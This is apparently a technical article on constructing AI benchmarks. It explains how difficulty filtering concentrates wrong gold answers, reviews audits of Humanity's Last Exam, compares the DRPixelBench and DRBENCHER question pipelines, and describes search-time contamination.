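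In mathematics, the first steps to increase variety raised word entropy from 7.11 to 8.63 and embedding distance from 0.621 to 0.676, but variety of behaviour barely changed, from 0.366 to 0.365. The generator had varied the settings and vocabulary of its questions without making them more useful for distinguishing models. A builder who checked only word entropy and embedding distance would have reported a clear improvement.

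The behaviour measure can also mislead. Two questions that every model solves have identical results even if one is about geometry and the other about probability. Questions with wrong gold answers can look varied because models that guess agree less often. Matching results are therefore a reason to inspect a pair of questions, and the case for removing one is much stronger if both also have the same template label.

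## How filtering for difficulty lets wrong answers through

A wrong gold answer makes an item look hard, so the closed-book and search tests tend to keep such items while removing many items with correct answers. This raises the share of wrong answers in the set.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 draft questions, and 5% of them have wrong gold answers. The filter model solves 90% of the questions with correct gold answers. On 2% of the others, its answer happens to match the wrong gold answer.

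| | Drafts | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 950 | 855 | 95 |
| Items with a wrong gold answer | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Share with a wrong gold answer | 5% | 0.1% | 34% |

After filtering, a third of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, although the filter changed none of them. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 66%. Two models that solve 80% and 60% of the items whose reference answers are right would score about 53% and 40%, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 13.

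The share of wrong items after filtering is

*w* = *e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)]

where *e* is the share of drafts with wrong gold answers, *m* is how often the filter model matches a wrong gold answer, and *s* is how often it solves a sound item. With the same drafts, a stronger filter model leaves a worse benchmark:

| Solve rate on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong items kept | Share wrong |
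|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9% |
| 90% | 95 | 49 | 34% |
| 95% | about 48 | 49 | 51% |
| 99% | about 10 | 49 | 84% |

To keep wrong items at 5% of the final set with the 90% filter, the generator could make only about one mistake in 190 drafts. Adding a search test would raise the share of wrong items further. If the test finds the answers to half of the 95 sound items, about 48 of them remain, alongside nearly all of the 49 wrong ones.

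Ambiguous items also pass the filter too often. If a question has two defensible answers and the filter model gives the one not marked correct half the time, the item has a 50% chance of passing, compared with 10% for a sound item. Grading errors have the same effect, because rejecting a correct answer makes a question look harder than it is. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a question whose gold answer is 3.5 m/s, for which graders inconsistently accepted 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. Beam's developers rewrote such questions to state the units, the precision and any constants.

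A builder who wants to report an error rate should therefore sample the items that survive the filter. A sample of the drafts in this example would suggest a rate of 5%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

People wrote the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), but its organisers used the same kind of filter. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, drawn partly by a $500,000 prize pool. Before submission, a program tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question passed if no more than one model got it right, to allow for a lucky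 guess.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but their main task was judging whether a question followed the guidelines. According to the preprint of the same work, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers were not expected to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

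About 19% of the attempts passed the filter. If nearly every attempt with a wrong answer passed, an initial error rate of only 3% would have risen to about 16% after filtering. This figure is rough because some attempts were probably new versions of the same question, and later reviews removed an unknown mix of good and bad questions.

The measured rates are at least that high. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to audit the biology and chemistry questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading based on the published literature. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

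The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI replied with lower figures. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. For the whole public set they estimate 15.4%, from a sample of 200 questions, so the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

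They also argue that outside reviewers misjudged some questions. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, while a reviewer might look for proof that it is right. Other questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which the literature may not cover. Some answers based on those experiments may be right, but if only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody using the benchmark can distinguish it from a mistake.

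These audits do not show how much of the error came from the filter, since they covered only questions that had passed it. Measuring its effect would require a similar audit of the rejected attempts.

### What correcting the answers changed

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. The researchers' own experts then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Two teams of experts independently proposed each repair.

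Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong gold answers. The models' results allow a better estimate. This table gives their accuracy on the text-only questions. "Repaired" means the researchers changed the question or its answer.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Repaired only, original | Repaired only, corrected |
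|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For five of the seven models, the score gain across all questions is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired questions make up about 26% of the set. This share is close to FutureHouse's figure, though it covers all subjects and includes faulty questions as well as faulty answers.

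One repaired question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The rate for each word is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so with identical models it is exactly 1. The original gold answer was that the rate is below 1 because of small numerical differences between hardware calculations. A model that knew the theory would have answered 1 and been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the difficulty filter.

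The models matched 8% to 20% of the original answers to the repaired questions, far more than the 2% in the worked example. This is probably partly because some repairs fixed only notation. Notation problems accounted for 95% of the faults in the wording of computer science questions. Among the faulty gold answers, however, plain errors were the most common problem in all five subjects with a breakdown.

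The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Models helped find the faults and suggest repairs, so a mistake that many models share could have ended up in the new answers, although experts made the final decisions.

Wrong answers affected the ranking less than they affected the scores. The order of the models on the full set stayed the same after the corrections, except that a tie was broken. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro on the full set by 4.9 points, down from 7.1. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first.

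### Answering with the evidence supplied

For an item written from a source text, the easiest remedy is to give a model the source along with the question and compare its answer with the gold answer. This would catch a gold answer of "12 centimetres" for the Corvane pier. The check doesn't limit the benchmark's difficulty as requiring a correct closed-book answer would, because the item can still be hard for a model without the source.

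Suppose the checking model, when given the source, agrees with the gold answer on 97% of the sound items and 10% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the items where it agrees would leave about 92 sound items and 5 wrong ones from the 144 that passed the filter in the worked example. The share of wrong answers would fall from 34% to 5%.

The check misses errors in the source. If 20 of the 49 wrong answers came from a faulty database record, the checking model would repeat the record and approve all 20, and about 20% of the remaining items would be wrong. The checking model can also misread a passage in the same way as the generator, so the two should come from different developers. The check also can't detect that another bridge, described in another document, fits the question equally well.

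HLE's reviewers had no such shortcut, because many of its questions have answers that must be worked out. For maths and science questions, Beam's developers had several models solve a question independently, and one of their checks accepted the question only if the models agreed. This suits training data, but in a benchmark it would discard questions that are too hard for the models, which are often the ones the builder most wants to keep.

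### Searching for other correct answers

*LoHoSearch*, a benchmark of 544 search questions, tries to rule out other answers before and after writing a question. Its program starts from a graph of about 7.6 million English Wikipedia pages and the links between them. For one type of question, it chooses an obscure page as the answer and three of that page's links as clues.

Suppose the answer is the Corvane Bridge, and its page links to the pages of its designer, a river and a ferry company. Each clue has a search space:

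*S*(bridge → designer) = all bridges whose pages link to that designer's page

Each clue must fit more than three bridges, any two clues together must fit at least two, and all three must fit only the Corvane Bridge. This makes every clue necessary and means the graph contains only one answer. A language model writes the question, describing the designer, river and company by their own links and properties instead of naming them.

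A bridge can fit the question's final wording even if its page lacks the right links. Search agents of different strengths therefore attempt the question. The program checks their answers and drops the question if any answer other than the intended one meets all the conditions.

Human reviewers discarded only 2.2% of the questions that reached them and adjusted the wording of another 22.3%. They could confirm a unique answer for 70.8%. For the other 29.2%, they found no other answer but couldn't rule one out, so the low discard rate is weaker evidence of validity than it looks.

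This method finds only the alternatives that an agent produces, and agents are least useful on the hardest questions. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 34.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the gold answer at least once in 16 attempts on 38.3% of the questions, compared with 9.3% in a single attempt. It would rarely guess an obscure name by chance, so those gold answers are probably defensible, but the test provides no such support for the other 62%.

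Beam's developers check the models' failed attempts for alternative answers. They sample several attempts at each search question, and a model compares any recurring answer with the gold answer. If the recurring answer fits the question better, the gold answer is suspect. If both fit, the question is underspecified, and if neither fits, the question contradicts itself. The developers drop the question in all three cases.

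A benchmark builder should have a person read these questions before deleting any, because many models can share a misconception, and a question that exposes a common mistake may be one of the most useful in the set. A model's stated confidence can help decide which questions to read first. After Zhai and colleagues corrected a set of HLE questions, the mismatch between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy on those questions fell from 63 to 28, which suggests it had often been confident in answers that the original benchmark marked wrong.

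### Comparing strong models with weak ones

A strong model should usually do better than a weak one on a sound question. When the weak model does better, the gold answer may be a plausible mistake that the strong model avoids. Beam's developers remove any maths or science question on which the weak model does better.

Their rule for search questions requires a lead of at least 12.5 points but exempts questions the weak model never solves. This exemption undoes much of the protection against wrong answers. Suppose again that we have the 49 wrong items, and that each model makes eight attempts and matches a wrong gold answer 2% of the time.

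| Rule | Wrong items kept, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Strong model must lead by 12.5 points | about 6 |
| The same, or the weak model never succeeds | about 42 |

When a reference answer is wrong, usually neither model would give it, so the weak model scores zero and the question stays. Removing the exception for questions the strong model can't solve would fix this, but it would also discard all the sound questions in that group. The exception does less harm in Beam's case because the questions are for training. A wrong answer there wastes computing time or teaches the model something false, but it doesn't distort a published ranking.

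Educational testers extend the comparison to a whole group of test-takers with a measure called item discrimination. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *IDGen*, an early method for generating test questions, calculate it as

*D* = (*P*_H − *P*_L) / maximum score

where *P*_H and *P*_L are the average scores of the higher and lower halves of the group on that question. They point out that a question no model can answer is as difficult as possible but has a discrimination of zero, so it doesn't help to compare models.

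How the halves are formed makes a large difference. Educators usually divide test-takers by their score on the whole test. *IDGen* instead ranks the models by their scores on the question itself. The table compares the two methods for six models, listed from strongest to weakest overall. A 1 means that the model matched the gold answer.

| Item | Results | *D*, halves by whole test | *D*, halves by this item |
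|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tempting wrong gold answer | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| No model succeeds | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping by whole-test score gives the item with the wrong answer a negative value, which is a warning to check it. *IDGen*'s version can never be negative, so it makes the same item look useful. A builder who wants to find wrong answers should use the whole-test version, preferably with total scores from questions whose answers have been checked, because the totals become less reliable if a third of the questions are wrong.

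Neither version can separate the hardest sound questions from most of those with wrong answers, since both kinds of question score zero until some model succeeds. A builder can recalculate *D* when stronger models come out. If they start to solve a question, its answer is probably right, but if they keep agreeing on a different answer, the question needs to be rechecked.

### Human review

Human reviewers can catch errors in a source and recognise an answer that is right but unexpected. How much they catch depends on what the builder asks them to do. HLE's reviewers had relevant degrees but still let many errors through, because their instructions didn't require them to solve the questions. For later audits, HLE's organisers recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and discussed each suspected error with the auditor and the question's author.

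Adding reviewers can also show that a doubted answer is correct. In the organisers' review, one expert sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Removing every question that any reviewer disputes would therefore discard some of the hardest valid questions.

A reviewer can check a generated item against its source text, which is much faster than solving the question from scratch. In the worked example, reading the 144 items that passed the filter would take about a seventh as much work as reading all 1,000 drafts and would cover 49 of the 50 wrong answers. The builder should record "uncertain" as a separate outcome, as Zhai and colleagues did, and leave those items out of the main score.

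### Is the filter unfair to the filter model?

Even if all the gold answers are correct, one can still object that removing every question a particular model can solve selects the remaining questions for that model's weaknesses.

Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 sound questions, including 450 that both solve. If A is the filter model, removing the questions it solves leaves 400. A failed all of these, while B solves 150, or 37.5%. Using B as the filter reverses the result, so the choice of filter alone decides which of two equally good models scores higher. The gap would be smaller if A's answers varied between attempts, because A would solve some of the 400 on a second try.

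*DRBENCHER* replies that the filter model sets only the difficulty of the questions, not the correctness of the answers. This would be a good defence if all models found the same questions hard. Model A would then have failed the 400 questions because they were hard for every model, and model B would fail them too.

The filter model's own score is clearly suspect, as Claude Haiku 4.5's below-chance result on Ovcharov's filtered exam questions showed. There is weaker evidence that filtering affects the rest of a ranking. HLE's organisers acknowledge that the filter is partly responsible for the benchmark's low scores. The highest-scoring filter model, o1, scored 8.0%, while DeepSeek-R1, which was not a filter model and answered only the text questions, scored 8.5%. The margins of error are more than a point each, so R1 had no clear advantage. It also seems unlikely that the filter generally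 penalises later models from the same developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 7.8%, and the filter had included an earlier model from each family.

In *LoHoSearch*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second of 11 models even though an older DeepSeek model did the filtering. It scored 16.0%, just ahead of the next two at 15.6% and 15.5%. The older model also helped write the questions, which may have favoured its successors and hidden a penalty from the filtering. Neither benchmark reports scores on the questions from before the filter, so these comparisons can't show how the models would have ranked without it.

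The reply is also incomplete about correctness. A filter changes the share of wrong answers in the set without making any individual answer wrong, and a stronger filter model raises that share. If the builder removes the wrong answers before or after filtering, the choice of filter model affects only difficulty.

A builder can reduce the unfairness by using filter models from several developers and leaving those models out of the ranking, or at least marking their scores. Repeating the filtering with a different model, as *DRBENCHER* did, shows whether the ranking of the other models depends on which model was used as the filter. The most direct test is to score every model on a random sample of checked drafts taken before filtering. If A and B tie on that sample but B leads by 37 points on the final benchmark, the filter created the gap.

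## Two pipelines followed from first draft to finished benchmark

DRPixelBench and *DRBENCHER* both contain questions that should take an agent several steps to answer, but their builders produced the questions and answers in opposite orders. For DRPixelBench, Hu and colleagues had a model write questions about scientific papers and then look for the answers. *DRBENCHER* takes numbers from databases, calculates an answer, and then writes a question that leads to it.

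### How DRPixelBench's questions begin

DRPixelBench has a fixed collection of 99,055 papers, mostly from artificial-intelligence conferences. Agents search its 1.06 million pages for answers, which may be in the text or in a figure, table or equation. Gemini 3.5 Flash drafted the questions in four steps:

1. It lists individual facts from the full paper, such as a comparison in a table. For figures, the prompt tells it to prefer facts that the caption and nearby text leave out.
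2. The program adds these facts to the paper's abstract.
3. Gemini writes a question from this enriched abstract, without seeing the rest of the paper.
4. It finds the evidence in the full paper and writes a short answer.

Starting from the abstract is an idea taken from *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), a set of human-written questions. This approach is meant to produce questions a curious reader would ask, not sentences from the paper turned into questions. But the enriched abstract includes facts from the paper's body, so the generator can still pick a detail and write a question to fit it.

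### The 14 filters

Hu and colleagues publish the share of drafts left after each filter. The last column, calculated here from those shares, gives the percentage of questions each filter removed out of those that reached it.

| Filter, in running order | A question passes if | Drafts left | Removed by this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coined names | It can do without the paper's own product names | 99.07% | 0.9% |
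| Self-contained | It has no loose references such as "this method" | 97.17% | 1.9% |
| Internal codes | It lists no labels that only the paper uses | 96.95% | 0.2% |
| Single focus | It needs exactly one answer | 86.15% | 11.1% |
| Answer shape | The answer fits its type, so a trend has a direction | 85.43% | 0.8% |
| Reader interest | A reader of the original abstract might ask it | 26.79% | 68.6% |
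| Phrasing | Its wording can be made natural | 24.79% | 7.5% |
| Sufficient evidence | A model given the evidence answers correctly | 22.06% | 11.0% |
| Relevance | The answer addresses the reader's original concern | 21.90% | 0.7% |
| Memory | A model without tools fails | 14.91% | 31.9% |
| Guessing | Rules of thumb don't predict the answer | 3.35% | 77.5% |
| Web search | An agent fails after four calls | 3.35% | 0% |
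| Visuals needed | For figures and tables, a text-only model fails | 2.82% | 15.8% |
| Text sufficient | For text questions, the same model succeeds | 2.33% | 17.4% |

The reader-interest test removed the most drafts, more than half of the total. A model saw only the original abstract and judged whether a reader would plausibly ask the question. The high removal rate suggests that the added facts often led to questions about details that a reader of the abstract would be unlikely to think of. The test does not measure how hard a question is.

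The guessing test rejected the largest share of the drafts it checked, although it removed fewer in total because few drafts reached it. It looks for answers that follow from rules of thumb, such as that more data helps, the paper's own method performs best, or removing a component hurts. The answer to a natural question about a paper's main claim is especially easy to guess. The agents' instructions include an invented example: "Does pruning hurt a small model's accuracy?" Most people would guess that it does, because pruning deletes parts of the model.

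This filter probably leaves surprising results overrepresented, so a model could score higher by guessing the opposite of what is usually expected. The grading limits that advantage, because an answer that gets only the direction right is marked wrong if the gold answer contains specific figures. The agents are instructed to include figures, but anyone who reuses the questions without that instruction may mark down reasonable answers for omitting figures when the question doesn't call for any.

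The last two removal rates understate how strict those filters were, because each filter tested only some of the questions. If human review left the mix of question types roughly unchanged, each filter removed about a third of the questions it tested.

The memory test removed 31.9% of questions, while a similar test in *RECON* removed 11.8%. But *RECON* removed a question only if two of three models answered it correctly, and it told the models to abstain when unsure. The difference in rates could come from these rules as much as from the questions.

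### Why the order matters

A filter can remove only the questions that earlier filters have left. Suppose a memory test would catch 30 of 100 questions and a web test would catch 40, including 25 that both would catch. If the memory test runs first, the web test will remove only 15.

| Order | First filter removes | Second filter removes | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, then web | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 70 (21%) | 55 |
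| Web, then memory | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 55 |

The same 55 questions remain in either order, but each test looks more useful when it runs first. A filter's removal rate therefore depends on its position in the sequence. To compare two filters fairly, a builder has to run both on the same sample of drafts.

The order also affects how many calls are needed. Hu and colleagues give percentages but not the number of drafts. If the 1,036 questions that reached human review were the 2.33% that passed every filter, there were about 44,500 drafts. Testing all of them on the web, at four calls each, would have taken up to 178,000 calls. Testing only the 3.35% that were left took about 6,000.

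Reordering the filters can also change the final set when a filter rewrites questions. DRPixelBench's first filter replaces product names with general descriptions, and another repairs awkward phrasing. Both run before the memory, guessing and web tests, so those tests use the rewritten questions.

### Why the web test removed nothing

By the same estimate, about 1,490 questions reached the web test. It apparently removed none, although the figures are rounded and up to about four could have been removed. With so many questions, luck can't explain this result, but several other things could.

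The memory and guessing tests ran before the web test and removed 85% of the questions that reached them. A search agent would probably have answered many of these, since it can also remember and guess. If the web test had run first, it might have removed thousands of questions.

Four calls may also be too few. On the finished benchmark, GPT-5.4 made an average of 9.2 searches per question and answered 51.9% correctly, even though the collection it searched contained the right paper. An agent on the open web has more irrelevant pages to sort through.

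The agent may instead have failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as being unable to open papers or read their figures. The last filter gives some reason to suspect this, because it keeps a text question only if a text-only model answers it after four rounds of retrieval from body text. So for every text question that reached the human reviewers, an agent with four web calls had failed but a model with four rounds of text retrieval had succeeded. If the model was searching only the source paper, the web agent probably had trouble finding that paper. The agent's tools are worth checking if the model was searching the whole collection.

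A builder could settle this by giving the agent questions whose answers are known to be easy to find. If it fails those too, the test is broken. If it succeeds, the test works, and the zero is good evidence that a short web search doesn't solve the remaining questions.

The web test is also a poor measure of how easy the questions are in the benchmark's own collection. When Hu and colleagues searched that collection using each question as the query, the page with the answer came first for 13.8% of the questions and in the top five for 26.8%. A one-search test on the collection might have removed some of these questions.

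### What human reviewers did with the survivors

Reviewers accepted 107 of the 1,036 questions unchanged (10.3%), edited and kept 393 (37.9%), and rejected 536 (51.7%). For each question, they had the answer, the page it came from, the passage or figure, and the full paper. They checked that the question was valid, that the answer was short enough to grade reliably, and that the page was correct and sufficient.

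At about ten minutes per question, the review took roughly 170 hours, or 21 minutes for each question kept. The pipeline used an estimated 89 drafts per finished question (44,500 divided by 500). These estimates assume that every question that passed the filters went to review and that the percentages cover only the benchmark's drafts. The true figures could differ because the same pipeline also wrote training questions.

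Half of the questions that passed the filters were later rejected, which is surprisingly many after so much filtering. One of the main reasons was that the gold answer contradicted the paper, which the evidence test should have caught. But Gemini both wrote and filtered the questions, so it could have made the same mistake twice. The memory and guessing tests would then have raised the share of questions with wrong answers, as difficulty filters tend to.

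Other rejected questions had answers too open-ended to grade, or needed information from more than one page. The one-page rule makes checking easier but excludes some natural questions. In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, 55.5% of the answers with text-only evidence drew on several paragraphs, though these may have been on the same page.

Reviewers edited 79% of the final questions after the automatic tests. Making a question clearer can make its answer easier to guess or search for, so the test results don't strictly apply to the published wording. Repeating the memory, guessing and web tests on 500 questions would take little work compared with running them on the original drafts.

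### Correct answers without the right page

GPT-5.4 found the page with the answer for 45.7% of the questions and answered 71.2% of those correctly, which is 32.5% of the benchmark. Its total score was 51.9%, so the other 19.4 points must come from questions for which it never retrieved that page. It answered about 36% of these correctly. The equivalent figure for Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, is 27%.

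Papers often repeat a result in the introduction or conclusion, and later papers may quote it, so many of these answers could come from other pages. Reviewers checked that the chosen page was sufficient, but not whether other pages also gave the answer. GPT-5.4 may also have memorized papers that Gemini, the filter model, had not. The agents' instructions forbid answering from memory, but a model may not comply. A closed-book run of each tested model on the final 500 questions would show how much of its score could come from memory.

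### How *DRBENCHER* calculates an answer first

*DRBENCHER* covers biochemistry, finance, geography, history and computer security. One model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the questions and tries to solve them. The process has eight steps:

1. A program finds an entity with numerical properties, such as the Zugspitze, a mountain 2,962 metres high. It also collects up to 20 two-hop chains of Wikidata facts about the entity.
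2. It picks a formula that suits those properties and calculates the gold answer.
3. The model turns each chain into a clue, preferring unusual facts. The program checks every clue against the chain and Wikipedia, and needs at least three clues from three different chains.
4. The model writes a question that describes the entity through the clues, without naming it, and asks for the calculation.
5. The program recalculates the answer and rejects questions that are ambiguous or that contain the entity's name or the answer.
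6. The model attempts the question from memory.
7. The model attempts it again as an agent with tools.
8. A diversity filter removes questions that are too similar to others.

One of the formulas gives the air pressure at a height *h*:

*p* = *p*₀ e^(−*Mgh* / *RT*)

Here *p*₀ is the pressure at sea level, *M* is the molar mass of air, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. For the Zugspitze at 15°C, the result is about 71.3 kilopascals.

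Calculating the gold answer with a program prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the inputs and assumptions can still be wrong. At 0°C, the same formula gives about 70.0 kilopascals, which is 1.9% lower. The final test accepts answers within 2%, so assuming a different temperature would use up nearly all of the tolerance. A question like this needs to state the temperature.

The two difficulty filters have these settings:

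| Setting | Memory filter | Agent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Browser, Python and specialised databases |
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Sampling temperature (randomness) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Question removed at | 5 or more correct | 5 or more correct |
| Maximum steps per attempt | Not applicable | 200 |
| Accepted error in the answer | 5% | 5% |

The agent filter is far more thorough than DRPixelBench's four-call web test, although it keeps a question that the agent solves in four attempts out of ten. Both filters are stricter on questions than the final test because of their 5% allowance, which lets an answer that is 4% off count as a success against the question. A builder who copies these settings should treat dates separately, as the final test does by requiring an exact match for history questions, since 5% of the year 1950 is about 97 years.

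### More varied in meaning, less varied in wording

To see how varied the questions were after the diversity filter, *DRBENCHER* compared 198 questions from each of four benchmarks. A higher Self-BLEU means more repeated wording, and a higher distance means more variety of meaning.

| Benchmark | Self-BLEU | Distance (Granite embeddings) | Distance (E5 embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DRBENCHER* | 0.384 | 0.295 | 0.248 |
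| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.229 |
| MATH-500 | 0.199 | 0.239 | 0.200 |
| GPQA | 0.168 | 0.261 | 0.206 |

The paper attributes the repeated wording to terms that questions in the same field share. Reusing formulas and question structures probably contributes as well.

The greater average distance in meaning between *DRBENCHER* questions may mostly reflect the choice of subjects. Two questions picked at random from *DRBENCHER* have about a 78% chance of coming from different fields, and a question about a company is naturally far in meaning from one about a mountain. MATH-500 contains only mathematics. *DRBENCHER*'s average distance could therefore be high even if its finance questions were very similar to one another. Measuring the distances within each field would test this.

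### What reviewers found wrong

The filters left 354 questions. Seven annotators reviewed them, and the paper's first author made the final decisions, accepting 268, or 76%. The other 86 had these faults:

| Fault | Questions | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated database entry | 30 | A company's figures have changed since the database recorded them |
| Ambiguous description | 24 | The clues fit more than one entity |
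| Claim that the model invented or overstated | 19 | A compound found in an organism becomes one "produced by" it |
| Wrong entity | 9 | The clues don't identify the intended answer |
| Fact attached to the wrong entity | 4 | A mountain pass gets a border that belongs to its mountain range |

Finance had 22 of the 30 database errors, and some finance answers that were correct when reviewed may now be out of date.

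The paper also gives a validity rate of 84% "excluding stale data", but this figure counts the 30 questions with database errors as valid. Leaving them out gives 268 valid questions out of 324, or 83%.

Validity was hard to judge. On the 159 questions that two annotators judged, they agreed 76% of the time. Two people who each rejected a random 24% of the questions would agree about 64% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30. Most disagreements were about whether the model had overstated a fact or whether a description was ambiguous. One person settled these cases, so the overall validity rate depends heavily on how strict that person was.

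Annotators were asked whether the clues identified the right entity and whether the question was clear. They could see the calculation but were not asked whether the formula suited the question.

The same model wrote the questions and ran the difficulty filters, so the filters may have missed errors that the model habitually makes. *DRBENCHER* acknowledges this risk and recommends that future work try pipelines with several models.

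### Does the 20% score measure browsing?

*DRBENCHER* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered only 20% of the 268 valid questions correctly. This is almost certainly a closed-book score, which measures recall and mental arithmetic, although the paper presents its questions as a test of browsing and calculation combined. The published test prompt contains only instructions to think step by step, name the entity and give a number. The settings list three attempts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per response and rules for retries, but no browser, search tool or Python.

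The results by subject fit this reading. These are averages for the six models tested:

| Subject | Named the right entity | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 86.8% | 5.6% |
| Computer security | 82.1% | 1.6% |
| History | 76.9% | 25.1% |
| Geography | 66.2% | 14.4% |
| Biochemistry | 64.0% | 21.9% |

Models were best at naming the entity in finance and security, but worst at giving the final answer in those same fields. They can recognise a well-known company without remembering a particular number from its accounts. The paper suggests that such figures are rare in models' training data, which would matter much less if the models could look them up.

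The ranking also seems to reflect recall more than browsing ability. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, scored 17.9%, and the difference between it and Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 18.8% on questions with one entity and one property to 7.4% on the most complex group. The paper treats this decline as evidence that its complexity measure works, but accuracy could also have fallen because the models had to remember more figures.

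The scores were low partly because the memory filter had already removed the questions that gpt-oss-120b could usually answer without tools. The final test largely repeats that filter with other models.

A model that scores 20% closed-book can score much higher with browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% on BrowseComp without tools and about 70% with search. MiniMax M2.5 scored 24 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro without tools, but only about 3 points higher with search. On *DRBENCHER*, gpt-oss-120b would probably score below 50% with tools, because the agent filter kept only questions that it failed on most attempts. This is weak evidence of how stronger agents would score, and today's best models are several versions newer than any in the test.

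Opus 4.6 also named the right entity 86% of the time without searching, so for many questions an agent can skip searching for the entity and go straight to looking up a number. This weakens the paper's claim that solving a question requires every stage. Reporting a run with the same tools as the agent filter next to the closed-book scores would show how much browsing the benchmark tests.

### What each pipeline establishes

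| Property | DRPixelBench | *DRBENCHER* |
|---|---|---|
| The gold answer is right | A person checked every question against the paper | A program calculated every answer, and people rejected 24% of the questions |
| Only one answer fits | People checked that the question was valid | An automatic check missed at least 24 ambiguous questions |
| Models can't answer from memory | One model failed, before people edited most of the questions | One model succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts |
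| Models can't guess | A separate test covers common rules of thumb | Exact numbers make guessing hard |
| A search doesn't solve it quickly | An agent failed with four web calls | An agent with up to 200 steps usually failed |
| A search can find the answer | The collection contains the page, and agents often find it | The values come from public databases, but the published scores don't test retrieval |

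A person checked each DRPixelBench answer against its source and repaired or rejected nearly 90% of the questions, so there is stronger evidence that its answers are right. *DRBENCHER* has a stronger search filter, and its stored formulas let anyone recalculate an answer when a database changes. The 268 accepted *DRBENCHER* questions are a better benchmark than the full set of 354.

*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* collects candidate answers from several models and checks each against every condition in the question, without revealing the gold answer. Adding this check to both pipelines could catch some of the ambiguous descriptions in *DRBENCHER*, as well as DRPixelBench questions for which another paper gives a different answer.

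*DRBENCHER* would also benefit from that benchmark's requirement that a targeted query can recover each step. A program could search for each entity's name and property, then compare the result with the value in the database. A match would show that an agent can find the value, and mismatches would flag some outdated entries before anyone had to review them.

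## Answers that appear online after a benchmark is published

DRPixelBench and DRBENCHER tested their questions with web tools before release, when no page yet listed the questions with their answers. After publication, such a page may exist. For example, an agent needed three searches to answer the question "A sinking pier closed a bridge for three years. At which college did the bridge's designer teach?" If the builder posts the question online with its answer, "Tarn College", an agent can find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. The question is then trivial, even though it passed every check and its facts haven't changed.

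Making a question more complicated doesn't keep a search engine from finding a copy of it online, because a long question with several unusual clues is easier to match than a short, common one.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as an agent retrieving clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. It differs from leakage into training data, where the model has seen the answer before the test.

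| | Leakage into training data | Search-time contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Those trained after publication | Any model with a search tool, including older ones |
| Does a closed-book test reveal it? | Often | No |
| Where to look for evidence | The model's ability to continue test items word for word | The agent's log of searches and pages |
| Remedy for a model already affected | Drop the leaked items | Block the pages and run the items again |

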